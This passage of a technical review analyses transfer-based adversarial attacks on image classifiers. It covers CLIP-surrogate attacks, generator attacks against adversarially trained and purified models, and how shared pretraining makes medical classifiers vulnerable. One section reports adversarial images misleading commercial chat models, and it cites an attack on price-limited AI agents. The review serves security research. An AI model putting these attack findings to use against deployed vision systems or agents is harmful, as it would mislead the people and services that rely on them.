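Xu and colleagues tested how much the list of class names matters. When they optimised for the desired class and ignored the others, the success rate on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.60% to 20.41%. Rewording the names, for example from "truck" to "heavy-duty lorry", lowered the success rate by at most about 5 points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant names usually had even less effect. The attacker evidently doesn't need the exact wording. But they didn't test a list made up entirely of unrelated classes, so it's unclear whether an attacker who knows nothing about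 the labels could do as well.

The random transformations mattered even more. Without them, success on ImageNet fell to between 0.42% and 11.52%, depending on the target's architecture.

### Classifiers trained separately from CLIP

The surrogate was a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The targets included standard ImageNet classifiers, public CIFAR models, and models the team trained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object classes. For each target dataset, the team optimised the pattern on different public images. The table shows how often the targets gave the desired answer at ε = 32.

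| Target dataset | Public images | Desired class | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Ship | 96.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Bicycle | 94.52% |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet | Barrel | 85.81% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | Hen | 67.14% |

Xu and colleagues call the public images "out-of-distribution", but they are also mostly everyday photographs. To attack ImageNet models, the team used ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes removed. For Caltech-101, the public images came from ImageNet, which also has a barrel class.

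Before the attack, the CIFAR-10 models for which the paper gives figures labeled fewer than 1% of the test images "ship", so the test must have excluded real ships and chance can't explain these results. Patterns for five other CIFAR-10 classes succeeded on 90% to 98% of images, so the models weren't simply calling every disturbed image a ship. Success varied more with the class on the larger datasets. On ImageNet, "sombrero" reached 69.1% but "Labrador retriever" only 23.0%. On CIFAR-100, "road" reached 93.1% on vision transformers but 14.6% on ResNets. Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on colors and other features that a perturbation can't easily imitate.

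The abstract's figures of 85% on ImageNet and over 99% on CIFAR-10 are for the most vulnerable models at ε = 32. At ε = 16, the averages were 30.4% on ImageNet and 71.1% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average is still far above the 11.76% that CD-MTA reached on a CIFAR-10 model at the same budget, though the target models differed.

The next table compares UnivIntruder with CGNC, a generator attack that here uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as its surrogate. This surrogate was trained on the same data as the targets, unlike UnivIntruder's.

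| ImageNet target | CGNC, ε = 16 | UnivIntruder, ε = 16 | CGNC, ε = 32 | UnivIntruder, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 39.1% | 35.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% |
| VGG | 42.8% | 30.6% | 80.8% | 65.8% |
| MobileNet | 41.0% | 49.4% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 11.8% | 32.9% | 56.9% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet | 50.7% | 38.1% | 88.4% | 80.1% |
| ViT | 3.7% | 14.1% | 27.5% | 63.4% |
| Swin | 10.1% | 12.7% | 49.1% | 40.8% |
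| Average | 28.5% | 30.4% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

On average, CLIP was about as useful as a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset. UnivIntruder's largest gain at ε = 32 was on ViT, the architecture its CLIP surrogate also uses, while CGNC did better on the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet targets. CGNC averaged only 28.2% at ε = 32 when it used the same CLIP model, so much of UnivIntruder's success comes from its training method.

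### Search engines and chat models

Xu and colleagues also applied the "hen" pattern to 100 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16 and submitted them to commercial services. On four image search services, between 53% (Google) and 84% (Baidu) of the results counted as successes, including other birds and objects that resembled hens. When only a hen or a close synonym counted, the rate was still above 40% on each service.

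They tested the chat models GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and reported success rates of 64%, 54% and 80%, which include answers that named both the hen and the original subject. The models named only the hen on 34%, 16% and 52% of the images. GPT-4o recognised the hen as an artificial layer on another 24%. With 100 images, these rates could easily be off by several points.

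These models are now several generations old. The revised paper cites research from 2026 but reports no tests on newer models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that must stay within price limits, also targeted GPT-4o. An attack built on one surrogate succeeded on 13% or 16% of attempts, and one built on two surrogates succeeded on 41%. These papers therefore don't show whether current models are vulnerable.

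The commercial results also can't show transfer across a distribution gap, because the companies' training data is unknown. The services may use image encoders much like CLIP. Xu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the high rate on Baidu.

### CLIP targets and separate targets compared

Transfer between CLIP models appears stronger than transfer from CLIP to other classifiers. X-Transfer's targeted version produced the chosen description on 57.2% of ImageNet photographs at ε = 12, while UnivIntruder made separately trained classifiers predict "hen" on 30.4% at the larger ε = 16. However, X-Transfer used 64 surrogates instead of one, and its unusual descriptions had fewer similar alternatives, whereas an ImageNet classifier can confuse a hen with a rooster or a partridge. UnivIntruder put "hen" among the five highest-scoring classes on 68.0% of photographs.

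*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* compares encoders under the same attack. The success rate was 82% on an OpenAI CLIP model, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP (a CLIP variant with a different loss) and 39% on InternViT. The paper calls these rounded figures preliminary, but they suggest that part of the effect is specific to CLIP.

### Does CLIP's training data cover the targets?

UnivIntruder's surrogate and target models learned from different datasets, with different training methods, but the datasets may contain similar kinds of images. CIFAR, Caltech-101 and ImageNet consist largely of everyday photographs from the web, and LAION contains vast numbers of them. If CLIP had, in effect, already learned the target's domain, we would expect a success rate close to that of an ImageNet surrogate.

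Exact copies are unlikely to be the main reason. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images in LAION-400M, compared with 2.67% in ImageNet's own training set. They also removed LAION images that were more similar to a test set than anything in ImageNet was. Retraining CLIP on the remaining images lowered its accuracy on that test set only slightly.

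Coverage of a whole style of image seems to matter more. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) estimates that at least 7.9% of the images in a deduplicated LAION collection, or about 16 million, are drawings, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. CLIP did much worse on renditions when it was trained only on natural photographs. Much of its apparent ability to handle a new domain therefore came from having seen that domain in training.

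Both studies measured accuracy, and an attack might depend on coverage differently. The 2024 team released its photographs-only collection, which would allow a direct test. An attacker could compute one pattern on a CLIP model trained only on photographs and another on a model trained on a mixture of the same size, then try both on a separately trained classifier of sketches. If the first pattern worked nearly as well as the second, coverage would explain little of the transfer.

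UnivIntruder came closest to an unfamiliar domain when it attacked a classifier that recognises 83 celebrities. CLIP's text vectors were of little use because a name gives too little information about a face. Replacing the names with four photographs of each person raised the success rate above 90%, but those photographs came from the target classifier's training data.

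## Adversarially trained and purified target models

Nearly all the target models so far were trained on unaltered images and used without a defence. Adversarial training uses attacked images with their correct labels. Purification leaves the model unchanged and cleans each image before the model classifies it.

In 2019, a generator trained on paintings fooled three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on 65% to 75% of images at ε = 16, and on 76% to 84% or more when its output was blurred. But those classifiers had been trained against weak, single-step attacks. A purifier published a year later raised one classifier's accuracy under the same kind of attack from 24% to 94%. Most tests of defended models stay within ImageNet, so they provide little evidence about transfer between domains.

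### Single-step and multi-step training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise

E[ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so methods approximate it in different ways. Stronger methods take several gradient steps against the current model for every batch. The attack changes as the weights change, so the model has to resist more than one fixed kind of perturbation.

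Ensemble adversarial training takes less compute than multi-step adversarial training because it uses single-step perturbations, such as those from the fast gradient sign method. Many of these perturbations are generated on other models whose weights stay fixed. The trained model learns to resist simple perturbations from ordinary networks, but it is more vulnerable to other attacks.

### Paintings against ensemble-trained models

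In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained CDA generators against an ordinary Inception-v3 and tested them on three ensemble-trained models. Two were versions of Inception-v3, one trained with perturbations from three other networks and one with perturbations from four. The third was an Inception-ResNet-v2. The table gives success rates on 1,000 photographs at ε = 16. TI-DIM is the strongest per-image attack built on the same surrogate.

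| Attack | Ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 (three) | Inception-v3 (four) | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 69.2% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Paintings | 99.8% | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| Paintings, smoothed | 97.6% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Comics | 99.8% | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |
| Comics, smoothed | 93.4% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
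| ImageNet, smoothed | 90.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 68.9% |

The paper again reports a relative gain over TI-DIM (86.5%) as an absolute one. The smoothed paintings generator's absolute gain on the ensemble-trained models is about 38 percentage points, which is still large.

The generator's training images matter far more against defended models than against ordinary ones. Generators trained on paintings and on comics worked equally well against the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, but the one trained on paintings did more than 40 points better against the ensemble-trained version. All of these attacks had the same perturbation budget, so perturbation size can't explain the gap. As before, the surrogate and target models were all trained on ImageNet.

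### Why blurring helps

Naseer and colleagues blur the generator's raw output with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter and only then clip it to the budget. The order matters. Suppose ε is 16 and the raw changes along a row of pixels alternate between +60 and −20. Clipping alone turns them into +16 and −16, a fine stripe that averages zero. Blurring first turns them into about +16 and +24, and clipping then leaves +16 everywhere. The stripe has gone, but the whole patch is now brighter by the full budget. (The filter also softens the photograph itself, which the example ignores.)

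A model that ignores fine stripes should respond more to the second version. Ensemble-trained models probably do ignore them, because they were trained on single-step perturbations, whose sign often flips from one pixel to the next. The stripes may be more harmful than the coarse pattern to an ordinary model, which has had no such training. This explanation fits the results, but the paper does not test it directly. One test would be to blur the perturbation after clipping, so that the coarse pattern could no longer take over the budget that the stripes had used.

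Early stopping probably works in a similar way. As training went on, the generator trained on paintings fooled the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 more often and the ensemble-trained one less often. The paper's example images show smooth patterns after the first pass through the paintings and strong local detail after the tenth. Naseer and colleagues therefore stopped training earlier when attacking ensemble-trained models. To know when to stop, an attacker needs an adversarially trained model to test on. The paper doesn't say which model they used, and if it was one of the targets, the results somewhat overstate the attack's success.

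On ImageNet, smoothing the paintings generator is a good choice for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence. It made the attack 9 to 16 points stronger against the ensemble-trained models and 1 to 5 points weaker against three ordinary ones. In other domains, smoothing weakens the attack on ordinary models more. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed CDA's output, the average accuracy of their ordinary bird, car and aircraft classifiers rose by 4 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 9 with VGG-19 and 14 with ResNet-152.

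### Different features, or fewer?

Naseer and colleagues conclude that ordinary and adversarially trained models rely on different sets of features. If those sets were largely separate, a pattern that fools one kind of model should have little effect on the other, but the smoothed perturbations learned from paintings still fooled ordinary models on 93.6% to 98.5% of images. It seems more likely that coarse patterns disturb both kinds of model, while fine patterns mostly disturb ordinary models.

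In that case, a surrogate that ignores fine detail should produce perturbations that work on both. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide the evidence in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained ImageNet models of 36 architectures at ε = 2 with "free" adversarial training, which needs less compute than the multi-step kind because it uses each gradient pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. They then attacked 2,000 photographs individually at ε = 16, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table shows average accuracy.

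| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.28% | 64.32% |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates lowered the scores of ordinary targets by 45 points but those of adversarially trained targets by only 16. Examples made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered both by 51 or 52 points, as one would expect if both kinds of model use the same features as these surrogates.

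Ordinary surrogates sometimes work better than adversarially trained ones when the surrogate and target belong to the same family. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. For attacks from EfficientNet-B0 to B7, the figures were 14.35% and 22.90%. An attacker who knows the target's family, and that the target has no defence, is better off with an ordinary surrogate.

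Awad and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced DenseNet-121's classification of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. This is consistent with the coarse-and-fine account, though a few example maps are weak evidence.

### How much depends on the budget?

Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the perturbation budget their models had been trained against. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that untargeted tests at ε = 16 can overstate transfer, because a perturbation of that size may simply damage the image. (Hanrui Wang is not the Wang of the 2026 benchmark.) They recommend ε = 4 as the main test and count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before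 the attack.

Attacks transfer much less often at ε = 4 than at ε = 16. OPS, the per-image attack that did best in the 2026 benchmark, had an average success rate of 71.9% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers at ε = 16, and 14.3% at ε = 4. PGD examples built on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled ordinary classifiers on 78.5% of images at ε = 16, while those built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% at ε = 4.

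The lower rates at ε = 4 don't prove that the high rates at ε = 16 came from damage to the image, because a perturbation a quarter as large would also exploit a shared weakness less effectively. Size alone is not enough to produce high rates, since PGD built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other classifiers on only 6.2% of images at ε = 16. Shuffling the perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did in 2017, would better separate image damage from shared weakness. The results do show that the advantage of adversarially trained surrogates, which is large at ε = 16, shrinks to a few percentage points at ε = 4.

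### Generators against multi-step training

The CDA results on defended models all concern ensemble training, so they do not cover models trained on multi-step attacks. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a later paper that introduced the targeted generator CGNC, has the same gap. It describes generators trained on comics and lists six "robust-trained" targets. Two of these were trained on single-step attacks, and the other four are ResNet-50s trained on stylised or heavily augmented images.

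The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues and is limited to ImageNet. One of their seven attacks, FAP, uses a generator. When built on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4, FAP fooled 0.6% of the time a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained with multi-step attacks, and none of the seven attacks exceeded 2.2% in this transfer. When built on the adversarially trained model, FAP succeeded on 30.0% of images, so that model was still vulnerable.

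That budget is too small for a direct comparison with CDA's 65% to 85%. Awad and colleagues did use ε = 16, and attacks built on ordinary surrogates made the adversarially trained targets misclassify about a quarter of the images they had classified correctly. Their attack differed from CDA's, but the result is enough reason not to generalize CDA's figures to all adversarial training. Neither team attacked a target from another domain. An easy next step would be to train BIA's generator against an adversarially trained ImageNet model and test it on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers.

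### A purifier trained without labels

Adversarial training has to be repeated for every new model, and it costs accuracy on clean images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, put the cost for ResNet-50 at 12 points, from 76% to 64%, for a budget of only 2. Their alternative, NRP, is a separate network that repairs the image and can sit in front of any model. Each training step works as follows:

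1. Take a clean image x and add random noise. Without the noise, the attack in the next step would start from a distance of zero, with no direction to follow.
2. Change the image within the budget so that its features in a frozen, ImageNet-trained VGG network move as far as possible from those of x. (This is SSP, the per-image attack that Zhang and colleagues compared with BIA.)
3. Pass the result, x′, through the purifier P.
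4. Adjust P to lower the loss d( F(x), F(P(x′)) ) + 0.01 · ‖P(x′) − x‖₂ + 0.005 · L_adv.

In the first term, F gives the VGG features and d is their mean absolute difference. This term restores the features, and the second restores the pixels. The third comes from a critic network that compares repaired images with clean ones, and it helps recover fine texture. None of the terms needs labels, and 25,000 photographs from MS COCO were enough for training.

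The next table shows the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 under CDA, with NRP and with JPEG compression, an older way of cleaning images.

| CDA generator | ε | No purifier | JPEG, quality 75 | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 97.8% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Paintings | 8 | 71.6% | 68.0% | 95.3% |
| Paintings | 16 | 23.7% | 18.0% | 94.1% |
| Comics | 8 | 94.0% | 90.1% | 95.4% |
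| Comics | 16 | 56.6% | 42.6% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 83.0% | 74.9% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | 16 | 30.9% | 18.6% | 96.0% |

NRP removed almost all of the attack's effect and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 points. JPEG compression made the attack stronger in every row, which makes sense if fine detail didn't fool this model in the first place. The effect again depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At ε = 8, the comics attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by less than 4 points.

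NRP also helped with object detection, a task it was not trained for. Attacks from a generator trained on paintings against a ResNet-152 classifier lowered Mask R-CNN's score from 59.9 to 14.8 at ε = 16, and NRP raised it back to 54.3. NRP reduced the score on clean images by more here, 5.5 points.

The classifier in the table was already adversarially trained, so the figures don't show how well NRP would protect an ordinary one from CDA. The attacker also didn't know about the purifier. Naseer and colleagues tested an attacker who did, but with a per-image attack instead of CDA. This attacker trains a stand-in purifier in the same way, places it in front of the surrogate and attacks the two together. Against the same classifier with NRP, the attack succeeded 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on the stand-in's design, compared with 17.8% when the attacker didn't know about the purifier.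 Knowing about it therefore made little difference, which may mean that NRP is hard to get around or that this method of attacking it was weak.

### Later tests of purification

Newer attacks do better against NRP even without adapting to it. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested them against several defences. Six recent pixel-based attacks succeeded on 37.7% to 57.7% of images against NRP, but on only 15.9% to 29.4% against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. The images were a random sample, so some of these successes may be mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack.

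The paper's own attack, LTA, reached 77.3% against models protected by NRP and 63.9% against those protected by DiffPure. It alters the compressed code that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder computes for an image, then decodes the result, which produces smooth, coarse changes. Shaar and colleagues credit this smoothness for the results, and CDA's results with blurring make that plausible. But LTA penalises changes beyond the budget without forbidding them. Its reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels corresponds to a root mean square change of nearly 20, more than a budget of 16 allows, so some of its lead must come from making larger changes.

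An informed attacker can succeed much more often than the 2020 test suggested. Wang and colleagues put eight purifiers, from simple blurring to diffusion models, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. At ε = 4, PGD examples made using only the classifier succeeded on an average of 16% of images. When they ran PGD through a fast three-step diffusion purifier as well, averaging the gradient over its random noise, the average success rate rose to 79%. (The paper reports 80.4% because its average includes the classifier with no purifier.) Against DiffPure, the success rate rose from 6.0% to 63.6%.

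The stand-in has to resemble the stronger purifiers. When a simple averaging filter replaced it, the attack's success rate against DiffPure was 7.4%. That attack used the same ResNet-50 classifier as the target, so a shared classifier is not enough to make the attack transfer. The attacker still has the exact classifier under attack and lacks only its purifier, and all the images are ImageNet photographs. In the cross-domain black-box setting, the attacker would have neither the classifier nor the purifier.

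## How much transfer comes from shared classes, images and pretraining

In many of the experiments so far, the surrogate and target models had learned some of the same classes, trained on the same photographs, or started from ImageNet weights, so they had more in common than "cross-domain" suggests. A few studies can serve as controls because they remove or deliberately vary one of these overlaps.

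Shared photographs seem to explain only a modest part of the transfer between ImageNet-type models. Shared pretraining can matter far more. In a test on retinal photographs, an attack reversed a diagnostic model's judgements when the attacker's model shared its pretraining, but only weakened it otherwise. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers that BIA often fooled very probably had ImageNet pretraining, while its CIFAR targets did not.

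### New photographs of ImageNet's classes

Jalwana and colleagues reviewed the tests of 18 earlier transfer attacks and found that nearly all used surrogate and target models with the same training images and labels. This setup is still common. The 2026 benchmark of more than 100 attacks by Wang and colleagues uses ImageNet models as both surrogates and targets.

Jalwana and colleagues wanted surrogates that had not learned from ImageNet's photographs, so they wrote a crawler that collected about 2 million images for ImageNet's class names from services such as Flickr and Google. The experiments use only 25 classes, ten of which are not in ImageNet. For these 25 classes, they removed irrelevant pictures by hand, about a quarter of the total, and trained surrogates on about 1,000 photographs per class. Some surrogates separated one class from everything else, and others sorted images into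 14 or 25 classes.

The attack uses the generator design of GAP, the 2018 attack, to turn random noise into a perturbation that doesn't depend on the image it is added to. The table shows how much these perturbations lowered the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers on average. In the last column, the surrogates are ordinary ImageNet models, so they share all their classes and training photographs with the targets.

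| Surrogates used together | One class against the rest | 14 classes | 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

The attack reduced accuracy by 4 to 14 points less with the 25-class surrogates than with the ImageNet ones. The average drop shrank from 65.7 to 56.4 points, so about 86% of the effect remained. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and labels lead researchers to overestimate transfer. Their results support this, but most of the transfer remained without the shared photographs.

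Even the missing 14% may not come from the overlap, because the 25-class surrogates were trained on about 25,000 photographs and the ImageNet surrogates on 1.2 million. The number of classes also differed, and in the first row of the table, going from one class to 25 strengthened the attack by 20 points without any ImageNet photographs. Training 1,000-class surrogates on the new photographs would have separated these effects, and the crawler had already collected images for all 1,000 classes.

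Some overlap also remains in the "pure black-box" columns. The team trained and tested the perturbations on six classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas, that are in both the new dataset and ImageNet. The experiment therefore removes shared photographs but doesn't test attacks on classes the surrogates weren't trained on. The 2019 test with two disjoint halves of ImageNet did, and its adversarial examples still transferred. The new photographs also come from the web, like ImageNet's, and show the same subjects. The paper describes no search for duplicates and does not give the surrogates' starting weights. If those were ImageNet weights, they would bring the shared photographs back in. The paper also gives no noise baseline or perturbation budget for these attacks, so the drops can be compared with one another but not with those of CDA or BIA.

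### Attacking the small classifiers

Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the test, using ImageNet surrogates to attack the models trained on new photographs. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.1 points for models that recognise a single class, 39.6 points for 14-class models and 48.3 points for 25-class models. (They report 38.0 and 49.9 for the last two, apparently because they averaged the rows in the order they appear instead of by number of classes.) The drop did not grow with the number of classes for every set of surrogates. With MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, the 25-class models lost 27 points, compared with 44 for the 14-class models.

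The paper infers that binary classifiers are inherently more robust and suggests using them where robustness is vital. However, a binary classifier has less accuracy to lose. The binary models averaged about 92% accuracy before the attack, and guessing gives 50% if the test set is balanced, so a drop of 31 points took them about three quarters of the way to guessing. The same calculation gives about half for the 14-class models and 62% for the 25-class models, so the binary models did worst on this measure.

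### ImageNet weights under X-ray and bird classifiers

To train a network for a new task, developers usually start with one already trained on ImageNet rather than with random weights. They replace its last layer and continue training on their own images. The resulting network can keep many of the features it learned from ImageNet's photographs of dogs, even if the new images include no dogs.

ChexNet, the surrogate in the strictest of the 2019 experiments, belongs to this group. *CheXNet* (2017), which introduced the network, states that its weights start from a model pretrained on ImageNet. Unless the 2019 team departed from this recipe, their surrogate was trained on the target models' training photographs before it was trained on X-rays. The surrogate still does not output the target's labels, but the experiment would not meet the condition that the attacker has nothing derived from the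 target domain.

It is less clear how much ChexNet's pretraining helped the attack. If ChexNet had kept most of its pretrained features, the ImageNet DenseNet-121 should have been the easiest target, since it has the same design and may have had the weights ChexNet started from, but at ε = 10 it was the hardest. Either training on X-rays changed the relevant features a great deal, or the attack relied on something simpler that many image networks share.

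The nine targets that Zhang and colleagues used for birds, cars and aircraft were very probably also pretrained on ImageNet, because this is standard practice on these datasets. *Learning Semantically Enhanced Feature for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2020) starts a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and then trains all its layers on the same three datasets. *Progressive Co-Attention Network for Fine-grained Visual Classification* (2021) does the same with the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101. Neither paper uses DCL, the method used to train BIA's targets. But the bird dataset has only about 30 training photographs per species, and a network would be unlikely to reach around 90% accuracy from so few images without pretraining.

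The CIFAR targets, by contrast, started from random weights, and the house-number and STL-10 models probably did too. So BIA worked best mostly on datasets whose classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet, and an attacker who has only ImageNet may have the data that shaped much of the target model. Measuring how much this matters requires models that differ in little besides their starting weights.

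### Pretraining in three medical tasks

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained models on three medical tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and finding cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. For each task they trained four versions of Inception-v3 and four of DenseNet-121. Two of each four started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They then attacked each model with adversarial examples made using another model.

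The team kept the perturbations small, about 2.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, so they would be barely visible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. The table shows averages over two gradient attacks and both architectures, with surrogate and target trained on the same images.

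| Architectures | Target starts from | Surrogate starts from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
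| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, an attack between different architectures lowered the AUC of a pretrained target from 0.94 to 0.24 when the surrogate was also pretrained, but only to 0.86 when the surrogate had started from random weights. The large drop depended on the pretraining the two models shared, because if pretraining had simply made the target fragile, both surrogates would have fooled it.

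The effect was weaker for chest X-rays. The pretrained target's AUC was 0.50 with one surrogate and 0.59 with the other, so much of the damage came from the target's own fragility. For lymph nodes, the effect disappeared or reversed. When the surrogate and target shared an architecture, the attack lowered AUC to 0.41 if both were randomly initialized but only to 0.61 if both were pretrained.

Bortsova and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase. The first is that pretrained models of one architecture begin with identical weights, which may lead them to similar solutions. This can't fully explain the increase, since pretraining also increased transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, whose weights can't be identical. The second is that both models keep features learned from ImageNet. If so, pretraining should increase transfer most where those features are most useful. Pretraining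 raised clean AUC by 0.08 for the retina, 0.03 for X-rays and not at all for lymph nodes, and the increases in transfer followed the same order. With only three tasks, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

A single-step attack transferred between randomly initialized models lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. To rule out simple image damage as the cause, the team shuffled the pixels of the same perturbations, a control similar to that of Xie and colleagues, and the AUC stayed at 0.85.

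### Separate patients, same disease

Bortsova and colleagues also isolated the effect of shared training images better than the study with crawled photographs did. They split each dataset by patient into two halves and trained surrogates on either the target's half or the other. The task, classes and amount of data stayed the same, and all models started from random weights.

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training them on separate patients weakened the attack on all three tasks. The attack reduced AUC by 0.30 instead of 0.42 in the retinal model, 0.19 instead of 0.27 in the X-ray model, and 0.20 instead of 0.46 in the lymph-node model. Shared images therefore accounted for about 30% of the effect in the first two tasks and more than half in the third. When the architectures also differed, training on separate patients clearly weakened the attack only in the retinal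 model. A surrogate seems to benefit much less from training on the target's exact images when the two architectures differ.

The share is larger than the 14% from the crawled photographs, perhaps because the medical perturbations were smaller or because each attack used only one surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues found an even larger share on MNIST, with very simple networks.

In another test, the targets had only a tenth as much training data, about 3,900 photographs for the retina, and the surrogates were trained on different patients. A pretrained retinal target fell from 0.88 to 0.13 with a surrogate of the same design and to 0.45 with a different one. The randomly initialized target only went from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was close to guessing before the attack and had little performance to lose. The lymph-node target is a fairer test of training on little data without pretraining, because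 it started at 0.81. It still scored 0.78 under attack, whereas a model trained on ten times as much data had fallen from 0.87 to 0.67 under the corresponding attack.

A target model with little data of its own can thus be very vulnerable if it was pretrained on ImageNet, even when the attacker has none of its training images. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of medical systems consider random starting weights, customised architectures and private data, as long as performance doesn't suffer much. But random weights did hurt the retinal model, lowering its AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 with plenty of data and from 0.88 to 0.61 with little.

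### What pretraining may explain about BIA

Like the small retinal models, the bird, car and aircraft classifiers have limited training data and features that probably come from ImageNet. BIA disturbs the middle layers of an ImageNet surrogate, where a fine-tuned target has likely kept much of its pretraining. This would explain why, with the DenseNet-169 surrogate, targeting middle-layer features instead of class scores made the attack far stronger on these classifiers but slightly weaker on the CIFAR ones, which had no pretrained features.

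But shared pretraining can't be necessary for strong transfer, because with VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA did more damage to the CIFAR-100 model than to the average fine-grained one. The fine-grained photographs also resemble ImageNet's in size and subject, and BIA's tests can't separate the effect of this resemblance from that of pretraining. Retraining the bird classifiers from random weights would help separate the two. The retrained classifiers would be less accurate, so a fair comparison would count only the photographs that both versions classify correctly before the attack.

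The medical results don't directly test BIA's setting either, because every surrogate had learned to diagnose the same condition as its target, so no attack went from everyday photographs to medical images. BIA's seven target datasets include no medical or satellite images. Bortsova and colleagues have published all their trained models, so anyone could run an ImageNet-trained BIA generator against the pretrained and randomly initialized versions of the same retinal classifier. If the attack worked only on the pretrained version, the apparent transfer from photographs to retinal images would depend on features the classifier had kept from ImageNet.

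### A theory linking attacks to useful features

If the same perturbations fool different networks because the networks share features, adversarial transfer should correlate with transfer learning, the reuse of one task's features for another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in a set of theorems in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*.

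The usefulness of a source model f_S for a target task can be measured by freezing f_S, adding one trainable layer g on top, and finding the lowest loss that g(f_S(x)) can reach on that task. Because g can only take weighted sums of f_S's outputs and add constants, a low loss means that f_S already contains what the task requires.

For attacks, they define two quantities. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations within the budget for models f₁ and f₂, and let ℓ measure how far a model's output moves. Then

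α₁ = average over x of ℓ( f₂(x), f₂(x + δ₁) ) / ℓ( f₂(x), f₂(x + δ₂) ).

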